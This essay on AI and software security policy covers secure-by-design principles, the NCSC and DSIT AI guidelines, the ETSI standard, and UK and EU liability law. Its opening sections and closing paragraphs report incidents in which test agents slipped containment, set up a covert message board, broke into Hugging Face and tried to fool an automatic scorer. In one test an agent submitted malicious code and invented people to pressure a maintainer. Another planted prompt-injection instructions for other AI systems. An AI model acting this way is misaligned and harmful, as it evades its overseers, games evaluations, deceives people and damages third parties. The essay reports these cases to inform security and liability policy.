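While OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, the agents got around the controls separating them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). They had turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, counted about 1,200 agents that communicated on the board and 700 that joined the attack. The agents already had answers to the test and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic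 scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week later.

Later that month, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those runs to its model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent tried prompt injection, leaving instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them.

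OpenAI's agents got past security barriers, whereas AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. To measure what the agents could do, both organisations had switched off or reduced safeguards that apply to public models.

Secure by design covers part of this. Isolation, narrow network access and live monitoring are standard security measures that a developer can plan before a test begins. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model keeping to its limits. A late repair can also fail, as it did at OpenAI. After the agents crashed the download service in early July, staff closed a known loophole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board, but by 8 July the agents had a new one and were back on the internet. An internal team had noticed the messages in May but, according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the repair did not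 know what the messages meant.

Cameron's demand that developers predict possible attacks would apply here only if they counted their own model among the attackers. Even then, it would not address why the agents behaved as they did. AISI (2026) later studied that separately as a failure of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as people intend and keeps to the limits they set). OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during training, which then reinforced it. Better isolation restricts what such a model can reach, but the tendency to cheat remains in its parameters, where no one can patch it line by line.

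## Who should carry the burden of security?

Cameron also said at Chatham House that individual users should not "solely carry the burden of risk" and that vendors should take on more of it. This claim does not depend on how well retrofitting works. Even a perfect repair arrives late, and with most software the customer has borne the losses until then and has had to install the repair.

### What secure by design asks of vendors

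The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NCSC and eight other agencies had set out the approach two months before the speech, in CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023). Cameron attributed the idea to the Five Eyes alliance, but it already had support outside the alliance, as the ten agencies included German and Dutch ones.

The agencies define a product as secure by design if its vendor treats customers' security as a core business goal before development starts and builds the product to give reasonable protection against attackers. They pair this with "secure by default", which means the protection works as soon as the customer switches the product on, at no extra charge and with little or no configuration.

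The agencies give three principles, starting with the one Cameron echoed, that the burden of security "should not fall solely on the customer". Under this principle, a vendor would choose programming languages that rule out whole classes of error, use parameterised queries to prevent SQL injection, and stop shipping products with a shared default password. It would also give customers, for free, the logs they need to investigate an attack. The agencies then ask for "radical transparency", which includes publishing complete records of a product's vulnerabilities. They warn against assuming that a long list means a bad product, since it can also mean that people are looking hard for flaws. Finally, they want senior executives to take charge of security, because executives decide whether it comes before new features and an early launch.

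On retrofitting, the agencies write that the necessary investment "cannot be 'bolted on' later", which is close to the New Statesman's headline. But they also let vendors introduce the practices into old code and repair it over time, and they accept that products built this way will still have vulnerabilities. Their overall position is nearer to what Cameron said in June. They concede that development may cost more and predict long-run savings on maintenance and patching, but give no figures. Menzies and colleagues found little sign that ordinary defects take much more effort to fix when the work is delayed, so vendors have some reason to ask for figures.

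The agencies want security to come with every product, as seat belts come with every new car. But carmakers fit seat belts because the law requires it, as it has in the US since the 1960s, not because an agency encouraged them to.

### Guidelines for AI

On 27 November 2023, the NCSC published its *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with CISA and 21 other agencies and ministries. The signatories came from 18 countries, including all G7 members, Chile, Israel, Nigeria, Singapore and South Korea. At the launch, Cameron said the guidelines would help ensure that security was "not a postscript to development but a core requirement throughout".

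The NCSC recalled the June speech in its announcement and presented the guidelines as an effort to address the problem Cameron had raised. The guidelines also repeat, almost word for word, her remark that security can come second when development is fast. But the speech was not necessarily their cause, since Cameron's own agency led the work on them and the principles behind them date from April.

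| Stage | What the provider of an AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Design | Check that the task needs AI, work out how attackers might strike, weigh security when choosing a model, limit the actions it can trigger |
| Development | Vet suppliers, keep track of models and data, record where training data came from, manage technical debt |
| Deployment | Protect the model from theft and tampering, plan for incidents, release only after security tests such as simulated attacks |
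| Operation and maintenance | Monitor inputs and behaviour, deliver updates automatically, treat major updates like new versions, share lessons with others |

The guidelines also cover who is responsible when several companies build one system. Suppose a recruitment firm buys a CV-screening tool from a start-up, which built it on a model rented from an AI company. Neither the firm nor the start-up can inspect the model. The NCSC therefore places responsibility as far up the supply chain as possible, so that whoever supplies an AI component is responsible for the security of the users further down.

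The exception is when a provider cannot remove a risk. It should then tell users what they are accepting and advise them on using the component safely. Prompt injection is one such risk, so an AI company could follow the guidelines, limit the damage as far as it can and warn the recruitment firm, but the firm would still carry the remaining risk.

Some reports overstated the industry's commitment. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed and "co-sealed" the guidelines. The guidelines do not list Amazon. They list Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Anthropic and others, only as contributors, and contributing did not commit these companies to following the advice.

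Security specialists quickly criticised the guidelines. In TechFinitive's *NCSC AI development guidelines fall short, security experts say*, Chris Hughes of the security company Endor Labs, who also held a fellowship at CISA, said the biggest problem was that vendors could choose whether to comply. He added that the guidelines offered little to organisations whose security was already decent. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at AppOmni, found them vague about practical steps.

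The text supports Thacker. For example, providers should apply "appropriate restrictions" to what an AI component can do, but the guidelines do not specify which restrictions are appropriate. By contrast, a programmer can implement David C's later rule for limiting an LLM's privileges, and an auditor can check whether it has been followed.

The voluntary approach did have the advantage of speed. Paul Brucciani of the security company WithSecure told Computer Weekly that guidelines are quick to produce because they need no legislation, and compared early AI to molten glass, which can take any shape until it cools. Anyone who accepts Cameron's case for acting early has a reason to prefer weak guidance now to a strong law years later, provided the law eventually comes.

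### A voluntary code becomes a standard

The British government then went into more detail in the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published on 31 January 2025. The code has 13 principles and adds a fifth stage, the secure disposal of data and models. For each principle, DSIT names who is mainly responsible: the developers who create or adapt a model, the "system operators" who put it to use, or the "data custodians" who control its data.

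Several of the code's provisions are specific enough to test. Developers who train a model on public data must document where they got it, and should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date. DSIT's reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered only after training, if at all. An AI system connected to other systems may have only the permissions its function requires. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but adopting the code is voluntary.

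DSIT always meant the code to become an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. According to its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), ETSI adopted the full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) names the NCSC's guidelines and DSIT's code as the standard's foundations. A company can now cite the standard in a contract, and a regulator can refer to it, but the standard is not binding on its own. In July 2026, DSIT said it would shortly update the British code to match.

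There is little evidence of how widely the code and the standard have been adopted. For DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), consultants surveyed 50 companies that sell security services for AI. Of these, 92 per cent knew of the code, and half referred to the code or the standard when creating or selling their services. But companies in this business are the most likely to have read the documents, and the consultants note that the sample is not statistically representative. There seem to be no comparable figures for the companies that build AI, whose behaviour the code is meant to change.

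SecureWorld's *UK Survey Shows Gap Between Perceived Security, Operational Resilience* reports that 16 per cent of British businesses had heard of a related code, the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which the government launched in April 2025. This suggests that such codes are not widely known outside the security industry. Ministers also urged leading companies to sign a voluntary cyber pledge, but only a handful did. A comment in *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026), from the defence think tank RUSI, describes a pattern in British cyber policy: a consultation, research, a code, perhaps a pledge, and then regulation once too few companies have signed up.

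### Why the market does not pay for security

Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's own chief technology officer, has made the main objection to relying on advice. Martin (2026) reports in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* that Whitehouse told the 2024 CyberUK conference that the market was failing to reward companies for secure products. In 2025 Whitehouse wrote that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that the commercial incentives were insufficient.

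The argument starts with the buyer, who can compare the price and features of two accounting packages but not the quality of their code. A vendor that spends an extra year on security therefore cannot easily charge more for it, while its rival reaches the market earlier and at a lower price. If attackers later break in through the rival's product, the customers bear most of the financial loss. Vendors can agree with the secure by design principles and still lose business by following them. The government accepts part of this argument. According to Martin, its impact assessment for new cyber legislation described an "information asymmetry between vendors and buyers".

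On this account, competition causes the haste that Cameron blamed, and a chief executive who puts security first, as she urged, may be acting against the company's interests.

Martin cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion, but that figure does not establish that a software vendor's negligence caused the damage.

Whitehouse's premise also fits ordinary software better than AI, because some AI flaws, such as prompt injection, have no complete fix. Better incentives would not produce one, but they might lead companies to pay for research, give agents fewer powers or keep some products off the market.

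### The law in Britain

In November 2025, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee called the lack of liability for software vendors one of the most pressing issues putting Britain's economic and national security at risk. Martin reports that the committee urged ministers to make the NCSC's voluntary code for software security legally binding, with penalties. The software code is separate from the AI code, although DSIT describes the AI code as an addendum to it.

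Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the same month. It focuses on critical infrastructure operators and their suppliers, and puts no duties on software developers as such. By late October 2026 it had reached the House of Lords. Earlier that month, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including the loss of human control over autonomous systems, and look at how to identify and report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports an amendment of 19 October meant to help the government learn how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats. Better reporting would show where AI products fail, but would not make vendors pay for the failures.

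In the budget of 28 October, the government went further, at least in principle, by promising to consult in 2027 on tackling "insecure technology at source" and on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin calls this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine the question, though it takes up one bullet point in 166 pages. The Treasury has not said which department will lead the work, or whether vendors would face lawsuits from customers, duties enforced by a regulator, or both. The government could extend a law that has imposed basic security requirements on makers of consumer smart devices since 2024.

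The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has made a more developed proposal. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a consumer injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the producer was at fault. This is known as strict liability. Parliament wrote the Act with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes counting software and AI systems as products, however the customer receives them, and compensating people for destroyed or corrupted data. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

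A claimant normally has to prove that a product was defective, which is hard with AI when even the developer cannot explain why a model behaved as it did. The Law Commission proposes that, in cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence, courts could presume a defect unless the producer showed otherwise. The company that chose to sell the model would then bear the risk that nobody can explain its behaviour.

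The reform would still leave a large gap, because the 1987 Act was written for consumers and covers only personal injury and some damage to property. A manufacturer that loses weeks of production after a cyber attack could not claim compensation for that loss under the Act.

### The law in the European Union

The EU has moved from advice to penalties. Martin reports that its Cyber Resilience Act will let regulators fine makers of insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties take effect in December 2027. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €250 million, enough to change the calculation that Whitehouse described. However, the Act covers products, so an AI model offered purely as an online service may fall largely outside it.

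EU countries also have until December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which extend strict liability to software. These cover defects caused by missing security updates, so a vendor can be liable for what it failed to do after the sale. The EU therefore makes vendors responsible for both early security and retrofitting, as do the NCSC's voluntary guidelines.

Lawmakers have been less steady on AI itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025. The AI Act requires cyber security for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. ETSI had positioned its standard to help companies meet the Act's security requirements, particularly for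 those systems, so the delay also postpones a legal reason to adopt the standard.

### How careful is careful enough?

Software companies reply that liability would stifle innovation. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, has lobbied against it on those grounds, according to Martin. The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that software has driven American growth for at least two decades while protected by an "implicit liability wall", and that lawsuits could halt that growth.

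This argument could still be right even though the companies that make it would have to pay. Cerf had a similar doubt about imposing security on the early internet. A small developer would also find legal risk harder to absorb than Microsoft would, so a badly designed law could protect the largest vendors from competition. But the growth that Hyperdimensional celebrates came partly from leaving customers to pay for breaches, and those losses should be counted against it. The EU's rules will soon provide some evidence about which effect is larger.

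The harder problem is defining the standard of care, the level of caution that the law expects. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, start from the fact that software will never be perfect. A law that punished every flaw would make every vendor liable, so courts need a way to tell excusable mistakes from careless ones. American proposals stalled for years over this question, and the Trump administration has since withdrawn several security requirements for companies that sell software to the federal government.

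*Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) reviews 123 articles and other writings on the subject, the earliest from 1967. Forty-seven discuss using standards for secure development as the test for liability, and 34 of those support it. Hamin and colleagues found a trade-off in any such standard. A short list of practices is easy to audit, but a company can follow it and still ship a badly designed product. A broad principle covers more kinds of failure, but vendors cannot be sure they comply and regulators struggle to prove they don't. Hamin and colleagues cite secure by design itself as a principle that may be hard to enforce in its most general form.

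The harm a flaw causes depends on attackers as well as on the vendor. The same flaw may do no damage for years, or it may let a foreign intelligence service into a ministry. Hamin and colleagues ask whether it is fair to hold a vendor equally responsible for a break-in by a well-funded state and one by ordinary criminals.

Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* proposes a compromise. The law would set specific minimum rules for the product and hold vendors liable for breaking them. It would also give vendors a safe harbour, or protection from lawsuits, if they could show they had followed a sound development process. For ordinary software, the minimum rules are fairly easy to imagine, such as bans on shared default passwords and SQL injection flaws.

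A rule against prompt injection would be useless, since no vendor could obey it. A rule about the software around the model could work. For example, the law might forbid vendors from selling an assistant that reads emails from strangers and can also send money without asking its user. ETSI's standard could be the basis for the safe harbour, though its vaguer provisions would need tightening first. Otherwise a company could gain immunity just by producing documents, and would have little reason to do more than the standard required.

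California is trying to assign the burden without waiting for such a law. On 16 November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the July attack in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the case comes to trial, a court may have to decide what a careful developer would have done, without a settled standard to apply. The staff's prior knowledge would then matter, since one of OpenAI's teams had noticed the agents' messages in May.

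Cameron spoke of dividing the burden between vendors and users, but Hugging Face was neither when OpenAI's agents broke into it during one of OpenAI's own tests. Safer default settings or warnings to customers would not have protected Hugging Face.
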